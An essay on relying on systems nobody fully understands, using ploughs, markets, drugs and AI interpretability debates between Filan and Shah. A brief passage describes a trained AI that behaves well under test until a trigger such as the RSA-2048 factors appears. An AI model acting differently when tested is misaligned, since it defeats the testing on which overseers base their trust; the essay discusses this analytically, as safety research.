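# Relying on systems nobody fully understands: when markets, institutions and AI can be trusted without deep understanding

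## The argument from the plough

Most people depend on systems they could not rebuild or fully explain. A patient takes a pill without knowing its chemistry, and a passenger boards an aircraft without knowing how its software works. Such systems are usually called opaque, meaning that their users, or in some cases everyone, cannot follow how they work. Opacity rarely stops people from relying on a system. The old question of whether it should has returned with AI models, which developers train on data instead of assembling from parts they designed.

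Reliance is acting on the expectation that a system will work. Trust is a narrower kind of reliance, on someone who must answer for it if he lets you down. A farmer relies on his plough and trusts his blacksmith. Low-level understanding means knowing a system's parts and how they produce its behaviour, well enough to predict that behaviour in new conditions. A track record is the observed results of past uses and tests, without looking inside the system. The dispute is over when a track record can substitute for low-level understanding.

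Some writers hold that in certain fields it cannot. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argues that alignment needs a deep scientific understanding of how training data shapes a model's insides and, through them, its behaviour. As a claim about one technology that may well be right. As a general rule about reliance it runs into a homely counterexample:

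1. A farmer buys a plough on the market, and the plough works.
2. He could not make the plough, since he can neither smelt the iron nor forge the blade. Nor could he set up, or fully explain, the market that brought it to him.
3. It is reasonable for him to rely on both.
4. So low-level understanding is not always necessary for reasonable reliance.
5. The same farmer would need to know more if he wanted to mend the plough or design a better one, and he would want better evidence if a failure could ruin him.
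6. So how much understanding he needs depends on his goal and on how much assurance he wants, where assurance is justified confidence that failures are rarer than a stated limit.

The example of the farmer is an ancient one. In *Republic*, Plato remarks that the farmer "will not make his own plough if it is to be a good one", and from this he derives the need for smiths, traders, a market-place and money. He is explaining how the division of labour gives a city good ploughs, and doesn't address what entitles the farmer to count on one.

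Steps 1 to 4 are only a counterexample. One reasonable farmer is enough to refute the claim that reliance always requires low-level understanding, but his case does not support relying on some other system that nobody understands. The plough is also the easier half of the case, because any ploughman can see roughly what the blade does to the soil, whereas nobody sees prices direct iron to the smith. And a critic can accept step 3 but deny that it shows much, because perhaps the farmer is reasonable only because the smith understands ploughs for him. Steps 5 and 6 contain the useful content, and they do not follow from the first four. They need an account of what different goals require and a way to say how much evidence is enough.

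### Six things to want from a plough

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach argue in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that no single kind of intelligibility suits everybody, because people want information about a system for different purposes. Their argument, which is about machine learning, resembles the first half of step 6. There are at least six such purposes for a plough.

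To use a plough, a farmer only needs to know how to hitch it, how deep to set it and when the ground is too wet. He doesn't need to understand the rest until something surprises him. *Importance of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter on explaining machine-learning models, likewise observes that most people are content not to know how a computer works, and start asking when it shuts down unexpectedly.

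Choosing between ploughs requires knowing how they perform, which is different from knowing how to build them. Later in the *Republic*, Plato has the flute-player tell the flute-maker which flutes are good, because the user has the most experience of them. That seems right for any quality that shows up in playing. It fails for flaws that playing doesn't reveal, such as a crack that will open next winter, which the maker may know more about.

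Repairing a plough takes local understanding. To replace a broken blade, the farmer has to find the fault and know how the blade comes off, but he doesn't need to understand metallurgy.

Rebuilding a system requires a full procedure, but not a full understanding of why it works. John Wentworth (2019) illustrates this with manioc in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. Manioc, a root crop and a staple in parts of South America, contains cyanide. The people who first farmed it used a laborious preparation that leached the poison out, though they could not necessarily have said why they did it that way. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the steps, which seemed to have no purpose. Someone who knew nothing of the chemistry could reproduce the safe dish perfectly by following every step, but could not tell which steps were safe to drop.

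That is the fifth goal, predicting how a system will behave in new conditions, and low-level understanding helps with it. Wentworth describes an experiment in which groups of people slid weights along a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best setting by trial and error, but their predictions of how other settings would do hardly improved. They had tuned the wheel without understanding why it worked, so they could have had to start again with a steeper ramp.

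The last goal is certifying a system for others. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), written by an algorithm auditor, argues that an auditor with a good set of discrimination tests has no reason to care about an algorithm's inner reasoning as long as it consistently passes them. This is hard to fault when the certificate covers only the tested conditions. But buyers use certified systems in conditions the certifier never tested. If the certificate is supposed to hold there too, the certifier, like the predictor, has to know how the system will behave in new conditions, and adding more tests of the same kind won't show that.

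### Whose understanding counts

The critic objected that the farmer relies on the smith's understanding. An exchange between two AI safety researchers, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, helps clarify the issue. Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020) proposed that developers should understand an AI system mechanistically, part by part, before they deploy it, so that they can tell whether it might try to cause human extinction. Shah thought this would be incredibly difficult. He had a lot of training in computer science and still did not understand a laptop at that level, even though engineers had designed laptops to be understandable and teachers had worked hard to explain them. He said he would be shocked if anyone could follow how a laptop loads a website down to the gates, the tiny switching circuits on its chips.

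Filan answered that he had never asked for one person to understand a whole laptop. Somebody has to understand the gates well enough to vouch for the sub-systems built on them, and somebody has to understand how the sub-systems combine, but these can be different people. The understanding can also be slightly incomplete. An engineer can treat hardware faults as a small random error rate and be, in Filan's words, "basically right". By that standard, laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them. Shah agreed and dropped the example. He had meant that understanding is hard to get, not that one person must have all of it.

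Laptop companies have collective understanding, meaning that someone understands each part, though no single person understands the whole. Step 4 of the argument therefore covers two claims of very different strength. The first, that the farmer need not understand the plough, is secure. The second is that nobody need understand a system people rely on. The plough doesn't support this claim, since the smith and the ironmaster between them understand it quite well. The market supports it a little better, and manioc supports it best. People ate the root safely for generations when, as far as anyone can tell, no member of the community could have explained the danger.

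Another commenter in the exchange pointed out that laptops didn't fall out of the sky; engineers developed them over years, understanding each component as they went. Shah replied that a neural network could in principle be built that way, if developers made small modules, understood them and combined them into larger ones. But he had understood Filan to be proposing that developers train a whole network at once and work out afterwards what it does, which is much more like being handed a laptop from the sky. People who build a system from parts gain a collective understanding of it as they go, but nobody starts with that understanding when a system is produced whole, and until someone analyses it, users can judge it only by its record. A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* thought the central disagreement about AI was how far people can trust complex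 systems that resist analysis into parts.

Understanding a system's parts doesn't guarantee that it will work correctly either. Shah noted that a programmer who writes every line of a program presumably understands it mechanistically, but the program still has bugs.

### How long a record is long enough

Step 6 mentions assurance, and assurance can be given a number. Let B be what the farmer gains from a season with the plough over a season with his old hoe, provided nothing goes wrong. Let L be the whole drop from a good season to one in which the plough fails, and p the probability of failure. His expected gain from relying on the plough is B − pL. This is positive when

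p < B/L.

If B is 100 pounds and L is 300, a failed season leaves him 200 pounds worse off than the hoe would have. Relying on the plough then pays, on average, if it fails in fewer than one season in three, so even a fairly unreliable plough can be worth using.

He doesn't know p, however. He only has a record. Suppose the plough has worked in n seasons out of n. If the true failure rate is p and the seasons are independent, a clean run that long has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that still sits tolerably with the record:

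(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. This is not quite the same as being 95 per cent sure that p is below this limit, because that would also depend on what the farmer believed about ploughs beforehand.

Putting the two results together, he wants 3/n to be no more than B/L, which means

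n ≥ 3L/B.

For the plough, that comes to nine seasons without a failure. The approximation is cautious. The exact limit after nine seasons is about 28 per cent, which is below a third, and eight seasons would have been enough. One failure in the record raises the 3 to about 4.7, and he would then need about fourteen seasons.

The number of clean seasons the rule requires depends much more on the stakes than on the degree of confidence. Moving from 95 to 99 per cent confidence only changes the 3 to 4.6, but the number of seasons rises in proportion to L/B. If a plough could fail in a way that cost 300,000 pounds, for the same yearly benefit of 100, the farmer would need 9,000 clean seasons, which no farm has. L also has to include every loss he cares about, so if losing 300 pounds would mean losing the farm, L must include what the farm is worth to him.

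A short clean record is least reliable for ruling out failures that are rare and very large. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a list of things its researchers should never assume, and one is that a model's average loss (its average error score) is low because it was low on 100 random inputs. Under the 3/n limit, 100 clean inputs still leave room for a failure rate of about 3 per cent. If each failure had a loss of 1,000 units, the failures alone would add 30 units to the average.

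The farmer can also satisfy the inequality by making failure cheaper. If a neighbour will lend him a spare plough, L may fall from 300 pounds to 150, which halves the record he needs even though he has learned nothing about ploughs.

### Four conditions

The derivation makes assumptions that can each fail. A track record can replace understanding if enough trials can be run, the trials resemble later uses, failures are visible and independent, and the system does not behave differently when tested.

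A track record needs enough trials, so someone has to bear the risk of the first nine seasons before any record can justify it. The farmer can plough a corner of a field first, where a failure does little damage, or watch neighbours who bought the same model. Neither works if the failure would be unacceptable even once. Shah made this point about extinction, where people must be able to judge the danger without ever having seen an example. Filan thought that scaling up slowly from weaker systems would not fully solve this problem. At some stage a system of a given power is used for the first time, and the problems might increase suddenly then instead of growing smoothly.

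The trials must resemble later use, because p has to be the same number in both. Nine seasons on light soil are weak evidence of how a plough will do on heavy clay. Filan's post gives further reasons to expect a mismatch with AI: the real world is hard to simulate, a trained system may influence which situations it meets, and other people may change their behaviour to exploit it. People don't change their behaviour to exploit a plough, so the farmer can at least list the ways next year might differ.

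*Visible and independent failures.* Carelessly prepared manioc tastes fine and makes nobody ill that evening, so it passes every test a cook is likely to run. The harm builds up over years, and a sick person can't easily trace it to the plant. A record of no known failures is therefore no evidence of safety. Independence matters because the derivation multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times. Suppose the farmer's evidence is nine neighbours' ploughs in a single season, all forged from the same batch of iron. If the batch determines whether a blade breaks, he has one trial instead of nine, and one clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. A shared flaw also raises L, because the farmer can't borrow a replacement if every plough in the district breaks in the same week.

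*The same behaviour under test.* A plough works the same way in a trial as on a working day, though a dishonest dealer can keep one good plough for demonstrations. A trained AI system might itself behave differently under test. Filan gives the example of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge, whose factors nobody knew. A system might contain a process that acts well until it sees those factors and then acts otherwise. Testers couldn't have included the factors in a test. When this condition fails, more trials don't help, because they all sample the good behaviour.

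If a condition fails, reliance may still be reasonable, but the record alone doesn't justify it. The farmer needs something else, whether low-level understanding, a way to make failure less harmful or someone who will answer for the result.

### When understanding repays its cost

Even where a track record is enough to justify trust, understanding the system might be more useful. Wentworth compares this to solving a maze. The usual method is to try a path, continue if it seems promising and turn back at dead ends. Another is to study the walls first and look for a long chain of connected walls with a single gap. Every shortest route between points on opposite sides of the chain must pass through that gap. Finding the gap can take as long as solving the maze, so it is not worth doing for a single trip, but it is worthwhile for many trips with different starts and exits because knowing the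 gap helps each time.

Wentworth calls this kind of knowledge a gears-level model. The name comes from a box of interlocking gears, where someone who sees most of the gears turning can work out the direction of a hidden one. A gears-level model could predict all of a system's outward behaviour correctly and still turn out false when someone looks inside, according to a test from another of his essays, quoted on the *Gears-Level* page of LessWrong, the forum where he published. He regards such models as capital investments because they take a lot of work at first but stay useful long afterwards, whereas the results of trial and error become less useful as conditions change.

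Under the rule for clean trials, the farmer's record starts again from zero each time conditions change, and he needs another 3L/B trials. If 3L/B is nine and a trial on a corner of a field costs him 10 pounds, each new kind of soil costs him 90 pounds. If learning enough smithing to predict how a plough will behave on any soil costs 1,000 pounds, the lessons pay for themselves at the twelfth kind of soil. A farmer with two fields should therefore stick to trials, while a smith who sells ploughs all over the county should take the lessons. Higher stakes also favour understanding, because they lengthen every new run of trials. The calculation favours understanding in one respect, because it assumes that the smith's predictions need no checking.

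*Systems that defy understanding*, an essay on computer systems, describes several kinds in which detailed understanding was impossible, impracticable or a waste of time compared with other ways of coping. In 2020, in an exchange with Filan, Shah made a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the cost of understanding an image classifier. Training one cost about 50 dollars, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years, or 2.5 million dollars, on understanding one, about 50,000 times as much. Shah also listed reasons to lower the estimate. Filan had already objected to Shah's earlier guess that understanding would cost a hundred times as much as training. He thought that guess was too high if it was based on the early work on image classifiers, because that work had taught researchers what to look for.

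The farmer can also let somebody else build the deep model. Trinley Goldenberg, in *When Gears Go Wrong* (2020), a short talk that took Wentworth's essay as its starting point, recommended building deep models only in one's main field and around one's most important problems. Elsewhere, Goldenberg argued, it is enough to know what sort of problem a body of knowledge applies to and what sort of answer it gives. When the details matter, one can hire an expert, form a partnership with one or ask one for advice. Goldenberg claimed that this gets 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the effort, but the figures are a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and the talk was deliberately one-sided.

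Phil Hazelden, in the audience, objected that knowing the inputs and outputs of a field may not be enough to tell whether the field can help. The same difficulty arises with hiring. A farmer who cannot judge ploughs pays a smith to judge them, and now has to judge smiths. This is often easier, because a smith has other customers and a reputation to lose, and the farmer can hold him, unlike a plough, to account. But the farmer still can't see how the smith reaches his judgments, and trusts them mostly because of a track record.

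## A plough bought on the market

A farmer who pays a smith to judge ploughs for him still depends on people neither of them has met. This section follows an iron plough from the ore to the field of an English farmer who buys it in about 1850 from a dealer in the nearest market town.

The smelter knows which pits give iron that cracks in cold weather, as smelters did long before chemists traced the cracking to phosphorus. He judges his furnace by the colour of the flame and the way the slag runs. The smith cannot smelt iron, but he buys it in bars and can feel under the hammer whether it is sound. He tempers the steel edge of the share, the blade that cuts the bottom of the furrow, by watching its surface turn from straw-coloured to blue as it warms. The dealer can neither smelt nor forge, but he knows which ploughs the farmers on heavy land bring back, and which farmers pay late. The farmer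 knows which parts of his field are wet and how deep the good soil goes.

So somebody understands each stage, at least well enough to repeat it, but nobody worked out how much ore the miners should dig for the district to have enough ploughs by October. The farmer relies on his plough to turn a furrow. He also relies on the market to supply ploughs, and spare ploughshares next year, at a price he can pay. These two kinds of reliance need separate explanations.

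### Tin and pencils

The classic explanation of the supply is Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning. Knowledge of what people want and what can be made from what is scattered, and much of it is local and short-lived, like a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half-empty. Hayek thought his colleagues had mistaken the problem, because they wrote as if a single mind already had all this knowledge. A central office could not collect it as statistics, since statisticians lump together goods that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

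His example is tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use tin cut back, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so their users economise too, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for the substitutes. Only a handful of people need to know what started it. Hayek thought it very significant that tin users don't need to know which cause made tin scarcer, because they should use less of it either way.

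The farmer's smith is in the same position. If the price of bar iron rises by a third, he may plate a wooden mouldboard (the curved part that turns the soil over) instead of making an iron one, and the farmer may have his old share re-edged to last another year. Neither needs to know whether a flooded mine or a new railway caused the rise. Hayek called this the price system's "economy of knowledge", and compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. He also held that people had stumbled on the system without understanding it, which directly supports the claim that one can sensibly use a market nobody designed.

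Hayek conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices work less well as they become more rigid. More relevant here, the price of bar iron doesn't help the smith tell whether the bar in his hand is brittle, so Hayek's argument explains the supply of ploughs much better than their quality.

Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) turned the idea into a fable. Read, who founded an American free-market institute, has a pencil tell its life story and claim that nobody on earth knows how to make it, although American factories make one and a half billion pencils a year. The cedar comes from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon, the clay from Mississippi and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. The president of the pencil company and the miner each contribute only a small part of the know-how, neither does his job because he wants a pencil, and no "master mind" directs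 the work.

Read was probably right that no one person could make a pencil from nothing, but the many people he described each know their own step. The pencil, like the laptop, is therefore a case of collective understanding. His political conclusion, that society should leave "all creative energies uninhibited", needs further argument, especially since his own list of contributors includes lighthouse keepers, whom governments have usually paid.

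### A toaster from scratch

In 2009 Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, finished an attempt to build a toaster from raw materials without relying on other people's know-how. He first took apart a £3.94 toaster, which had 404 parts according to The Marginalian (2011). In his project notes, published by Dezeen as *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009), he reported that a true copy would have taken nearly 100 materials. He settled for five: iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic.

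Thwaites visited disused mines in England, Scotland and Wales. According to *Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box*, by the psychologist Frank Keil, he found his pickaxe useless at an iron mine and came home with 40 kilograms of rich ore that a veteran miner had given him. His first furnace, modelled on historical descriptions, produced something like iron but not good enough to use, so he smelted the ore in a microwave oven. His attempt to make plastic failed. The project took nine months, 2,000 miles of travel and three microwaves, according to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*, and it cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the original toaster.

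Thwaites's finished toaster worked for about five seconds. In a post on Econlib (2013), a teacher thought it was a mistake that students kept writing that he had "succeeded", even though they had noticed that he bought many of his materials and travelled on trains he hadn't built.

Thwaites was only one art student, and a metallurgist and a chemist would have got further, so his struggle doesn't measure how hard toasters are to build. Still, he had always known how to use a toaster but lacked most of the procedure for rebuilding one. Drawing on Lewis Dartnell's book about restarting civilisation after a disaster, Keil notes that even communities of specialists would find the job immensely difficult. Collective understanding can die with the people who hold it, even though the ploughs and toasters keep working for a while.

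### Confident about zips

People often overestimate how well they understand the everyday things they use. Keil and his colleague Leonid Rozenblit published experiments on this in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their design. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they next wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell when they rated themselves again. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

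*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion to be much smaller for facts and for stories such as film plots, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. The farmer therefore probably knows whether he can use a plough, but is likely to overestimate how well he could explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse these two kinds of knowledge because ordinary language does not clearly distinguish them. Somebody who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry the sound.

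Later work suggests that some of the drop in ratings reflects a general loss of confidence, rather than the discovery of a gap in one's knowledge of a particular device. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the other five devices as well as the one they had explained. In two further experiments, the researchers added a control group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything, and again found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of others.

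Still, the gaps in people's understanding are real. When British adults who were not keen cyclists had to complete a sketch of a bicycle, more than four in ten misplaced the frame, pedals or chain. Many drew the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Yet nearly all of those who seldom or never cycled had learned to ride. The danger comes when someone who knows how to use a thing tries to repair it with the same confidence.

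### What the buyer has instead of metallurgy

A farmer who doesn't understand his plough needs some other good reason to rely on it. One reason is that he can quickly tell if it's bad. A bad plough rides up out of the ground, or the slice of earth falls back into the furrow, and he can see this before he has crossed the field. By then he has lost a morning. At worst he loses some days of the sowing season while he finds another plough, which he will in a working market. Hayek wrote that goods keep flowing partly through "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver".

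The farmer also talks to his neighbours. If forty of them have each used the same model for two seasons without a failure, those eighty seasons are enough to rule out failure rates above about 4 per cent a season, as long as the ploughs don't share a flaw. The dealer knows they talk. If he sells a bad plough, he may lose next spring's harrow sales to the dealer across the square.

If all this fails, the farmer can sue. Under Britain's Sale of Goods Act of 1893, which put into statute a rule that judges had been developing for decades, a buyer who tells a dealer what he wants the goods for, and relies on the dealer's skill or judgment, has a claim if they are not reasonably fit for that purpose. The farmer doesn't need to show that he understood ploughs, and it helps his case that he relied on a dealer who was supposed to understand them. The dealer has a similar claim on the maker, so the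 loss can be passed back along the chain of sellers to someone who knows about iron.

The most important of these protections is that a bad plough fails visibly, because the others depend on it. If farmers couldn't tell good ploughs from bad, neighbours would have nothing useful to report, dealers would compete on appearance, and a court would have no evidence to hear.

Farmers also had public trials. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, founded in 1838, tried ploughs at its shows, and New York's state agricultural society held a large trial at Utica in 1867. Judges examined the furrows and measured draught, the force needed to pull the plough. Their instrument was a dynamometer, essentially a spring balance hitched between the horses and the plough.

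A buyer could use the draught figure without knowing how the plough achieved it. The unit of horsepower is based on an estimate that a horse walking at two and a half miles an hour can keep up a pull of about 150 pounds. Suppose two ploughs cut the same furrow in the same soil, one with a draught of 300 pounds and the other with 400. The first needs two horses and the second three. With a furrow nine inches wide, ploughing an acre means walking eleven miles, so the farmer who buys the second plough must work an extra horse for eleven miles on every acre he ploughs.

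The figure applied only to the soil in the trial, since heavy ground can easily double the pull needed. A day's work also could not show whether the share would last three winters, and the maker had an incentive to send the best ploughman he could hire.

### Lemons and needless repairs

The protections weaken when the buyer can't judge quality before he pays. George Akerlof's paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), titled after American slang for bad used cars, showed that a market can collapse for this reason alone. To apply his numbers to ploughs, suppose a second-hand plough is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to 20 pounds to its owner, and is always worth 50% more to a buyer. Every plough could then be sold at a price that benefits both sides, but only the owners know how good their ploughs are.

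Let the price be P, up to 20 pounds. Only owners who value their ploughs at less than P will sell, so the ploughs on offer are worth P/2 to their owners on average. To a buyer they are worth

1.5 × P/2 = 0.75P.

The buyer would pay P for a plough worth, on average, only three-quarters of P to him. If he offers less, the better ploughs leave the market, and the rest are again worth only three-quarters of his offer. Offering more than 20 pounds doesn't help either, because the average plough is worth only 15 to him. So nobody buys, even though buyers and sellers would all gain from trading.

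People do buy second-hand ploughs. Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names, among other things, as ways markets deal with the problem. A guarantee works because it costs less to offer on a good plough than on a bad one. The buyer must also be able to tell, eventually, that the plough has failed.

With some goods, the farmer can't tell even after using them whether he needed them. Economists call these credence goods, and repairs are the standard example. The smith says that the ploughshare is worn out and fits a new one. The plough then runs well, but the farmer will never know whether it would have run just as well with the old share. Satisfied customers are therefore no evidence that the repairs were needed, and a guarantee on the new share doesn't protect the farmer against buying one he didn't need.

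The philosopher Lisa Herzog, in *The Epistemic Seduction of Markets*, describes a similar purchase after a bicycle accident damaged her teeth. She spent hours reading reviews and phoning clinics, but still had no idea which would do competent work at a price she could afford. Some suspiciously cheap offers had good reviews, while others were expensive and she wondered how much of the fee went on rent. She chose a friendly elderly dentist with a mid-priced offer. The bridge he fitted has lasted for years, which she attributes to luck. Its survival is good evidence that he made it well, but not that it was the best treatment for her. Patients mostly rely on licensing examinations and the doctor's professional conscience to settle such questions. Herzog worries that competition can weaken that conscience, since suppliers can cut corners more easily when buyers know less.

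### Good furrows and lost soil

A plough can also pass every test its buyers apply and still do great harm. When the First World War cut off Russian wheat exports, much of which had passed through the Dardanelles, the price of American wheat roughly doubled. Like the tin users in Hayek's example, who use less tin when its price rises, farmers on the southern Great Plains didn't need to know the cause. They saw the price and broke more grassland. When prices fell after the war, many ploughed still more to cover their debts, now with tractors and disc ploughs that could work dry ground quickly.

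The ploughs cut the sod cheaply on millions of acres, and for some years the harvests were good. When drought came in the early 1930s, the grass roots that had mostly held the soil through earlier droughts were gone, and the wind took the topsoil. In May 1934 one storm carried it as far as the Atlantic coast. Drought would have hurt these farmers anyway, but ploughing so much land helped turn a run of dry years into the Dust Bowl.

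Nobody could have foreseen this by inspecting furrows, however many. A farmer judged a plough by whether it turned the soil cheaply, not by whether the land would still grow wheat in twenty years. His experience included no test of that, because the good years had been wet. The failure went unseen until it was enormous. The farms' failures were also far from independent, since the same drought struck every farm at once and soil from one man's bare field blew over his neighbour's crop. The ordinary protections did not help. The buyer had no complaint against the dealer, whose plough did what he had promised, and a neighbour who sued would have had to show whose dust it was.

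### What stands behind a price

Herzog thinks cases like this show a mistake in the usual lesson people take from Hayek, that prices pool scattered knowledge better than any planner could. She calls this the epistemic argument for markets, and in her view it relies on three unstated assumptions: that satisfying people's existing preferences is what matters, that buyers know what they want, and that prices include all the costs.

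She denies that any of the three is generally true. A preference counts in the market only if the person who has it can pay, so a farmer too poor to buy a plough adds nothing to demand, however badly he needs one. Advertisers create some of the preferences that markets then satisfy. Buyers often cannot judge what they are getting, as she could not with her dentist. Some sales also harm people who take no part in them. Her example is the cheap air ticket, whose price leaves out most of the damage that the flight's carbon dioxide does to other people. The price of wheat in 1920 similarly left out the loss of topsoil.

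Her own proposal concerns what she calls "epistemic infrastructures", the food inspections, professional examinations, labels and review sites that let shoppers consider only price and quality. When these work well, markets look the way Hayek described them. She concludes that the epistemic argument, properly understood, supports careful regulation over free markets. The infrastructure also needs defending, because companies lobby over it. Britain adopted red, yellow and green labels for fat and sugar on food packets, but in 2011 lobbyists defeated a similar scheme for the European Union.

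The plough example supports her conclusion in part. The farmer's confidence rested on courts and public trials as well as on price, and without them he would have had much less reason for it. A Hayekian can accept this and still resist her conclusion. The Royal Agricultural Society was a private body that farmers and landowners set up for themselves. Hayek claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the price system that kept certain advantages, above all people's freedom to choose their own work and use their own knowledge in it. Craig Duddy (2026), in *Ignorance and Humility*, argues in the same tradition that we should judge institutions by how they cope with ignorance, because everybody is ignorant, including regulators. Even a wholly benevolent planner would lack the knowledge that planning needs.

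The history of the plains partly supports this reply. In 1909 the federal Bureau of Soils had described the soil as an indestructible asset that could not be used up, and during the war the government guaranteed farmers a high price for wheat. A regulator with those beliefs would have told them to keep ploughing. The Hayekian point is therefore a good one against central planning, but it is weaker against Herzog, who doesn't want central planning and says that the planned economies did worse. She wants prices to include costs that they leave out. A tax can do this without a central office holding all the local knowledge, which Hayek thought impossible, but somebody still has to know that the cost exists. In this case a few people did. John Wesley Powell, the explorer and geologist, had warned Congress in 1878 that much of the arid West was too dry for ordinary farming without irrigation.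 But the people who bought and sold wheat had no need to act on what he knew, so the price of wheat never included that cost.

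## Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Provigil is a pill that keeps people awake. In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain quotes from the section of its leaflet on the drug's mechanism of action: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown."

Somebody understood each step in making a plough or a pencil. Chemists know how to make this pill, and doctors know whom to give it to, but nobody knows what the molecule does in the brain to keep a person awake. If people are right to take it anyway, it must be because of the drug's record, and medicine has developed unusually good ways of producing such records.

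### Aspirin and ether

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German firm Bayer, made the first pure sample of acetylsalicylic acid in August 1897. Bayer began selling it as Aspirin in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, a review of painkillers. By 1904 annual production had reached nearly 26 tonnes, or about 50 million doses of half a gram. In 1971 John Vane, a British pharmacologist, showed that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and swelling. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1982. Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, when researchers in Chicago worked out how aspirin blocks the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. Both dates are defensible, because an explanation can always be made more detailed.

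Not knowing how the drug worked for 72 years did very little harm to people who took it for headaches. They could tell within an hour or so whether a pill had worked, a pill that failed did little damage, and they had millions of separate headaches to try it on.

The record revealed much less about aspirin's other effects. After Vane's discovery, researchers found that aspirin also acts on platelets, the blood cells that start clots. In a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988, a month of aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease by 23 per cent. By then, millions of people had taken aspirin for decades without knowing it was also a heart medicine. They had also given it to their children without knowing it could be dangerous. Around 1980, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal swelling of the brain in children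 recovering from flu or chickenpox. American doctors reported 555 cases in the worst year, but after officials warned parents, cases fell to no more than 36 a year from 1987. The officials were right to act before they knew how aspirin contributed to the disease.

General anaesthesia is an older case. William Morton demonstrated ether on a surgical patient in Boston in 1846, and more than 300 million people a year now have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the less of it a patient needs. They supposed that the drugs worked by getting into the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same relationship in the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, a protein that contains no fat, so the correlation no longer favoured the fat theory.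 *Touch, light, wounding*, a paper on what anaesthetics do to plants, tells this history and describes the mechanism as still unclear.

Researchers have since found many of the proteins involved. Many anaesthetics act on a receptor that quietens nerve cells, while ketamine blocks a different one. Nobody has explained how such different molecules produce the same loss of consciousness. According to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, it is also unclear which known targets matter most for the clinical effect. Researchers know less about the brain circuits involved than about the proteins.

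An anaesthetist can manage without this knowledge because she watches the patient throughout. If his blood pressure drops, she sees it within minutes and adjusts the dose. Waking during surgery is harder to detect, because many operations require a drug that paralyses the muscles, and a paralysed patient who wakes up cannot tell anyone. A British national audit published in 2014 estimated that about one patient in 19,000 later reported being aware during an operation. The figure was about one in 8,000 when the anaesthetist had used a paralysing drug and one in 136,000 when she had not. A complete theory would help most here, because engineers would then know what a monitor of consciousness has to measure.

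### What a trial can show without biology

With most illnesses, it is harder to tell whether a treatment works than it is with a headache. Patients recover or die for many reasons, and a doctor cannot see what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. Bloodletting kept its reputation for centuries because some patients got better after it.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug. If researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 patients, the two groups will be about equal in age, severity of illness and anything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody has thought of. If the groups then fare more differently than chance could plausibly explain, the drug made the difference. Researchers can conclude this without a theory of the disease, as long as the coin is fair and they count the results honestly.

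A trial also has to account for people behaving differently under test, even though the drug itself does not. Patients feel better when they expect to, and doctors tend to see what they hope for. Researchers therefore give the comparison group a dummy pill and, where they can, keep everybody from knowing who has which. Trials are less good at matching how a drug will later be used, because researchers often leave out pregnant women, the very old and people who take several other drugs.

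American law follows the same reasoning. Since 1962 a company that wants to sell a new drug has had to provide "substantial evidence" of its effect from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", as well as showing that it is safe enough. The company doesn't have to explain the effect. If nobody knows the mechanism, the labelling rules require the company to state this in the leaflet, which is why the statement appears in Provigil's. Understanding the mechanism can still reduce the proof required a little, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may accept one good trial instead of the usual two if other evidence, which can include evidence about the mechanism, supports it.

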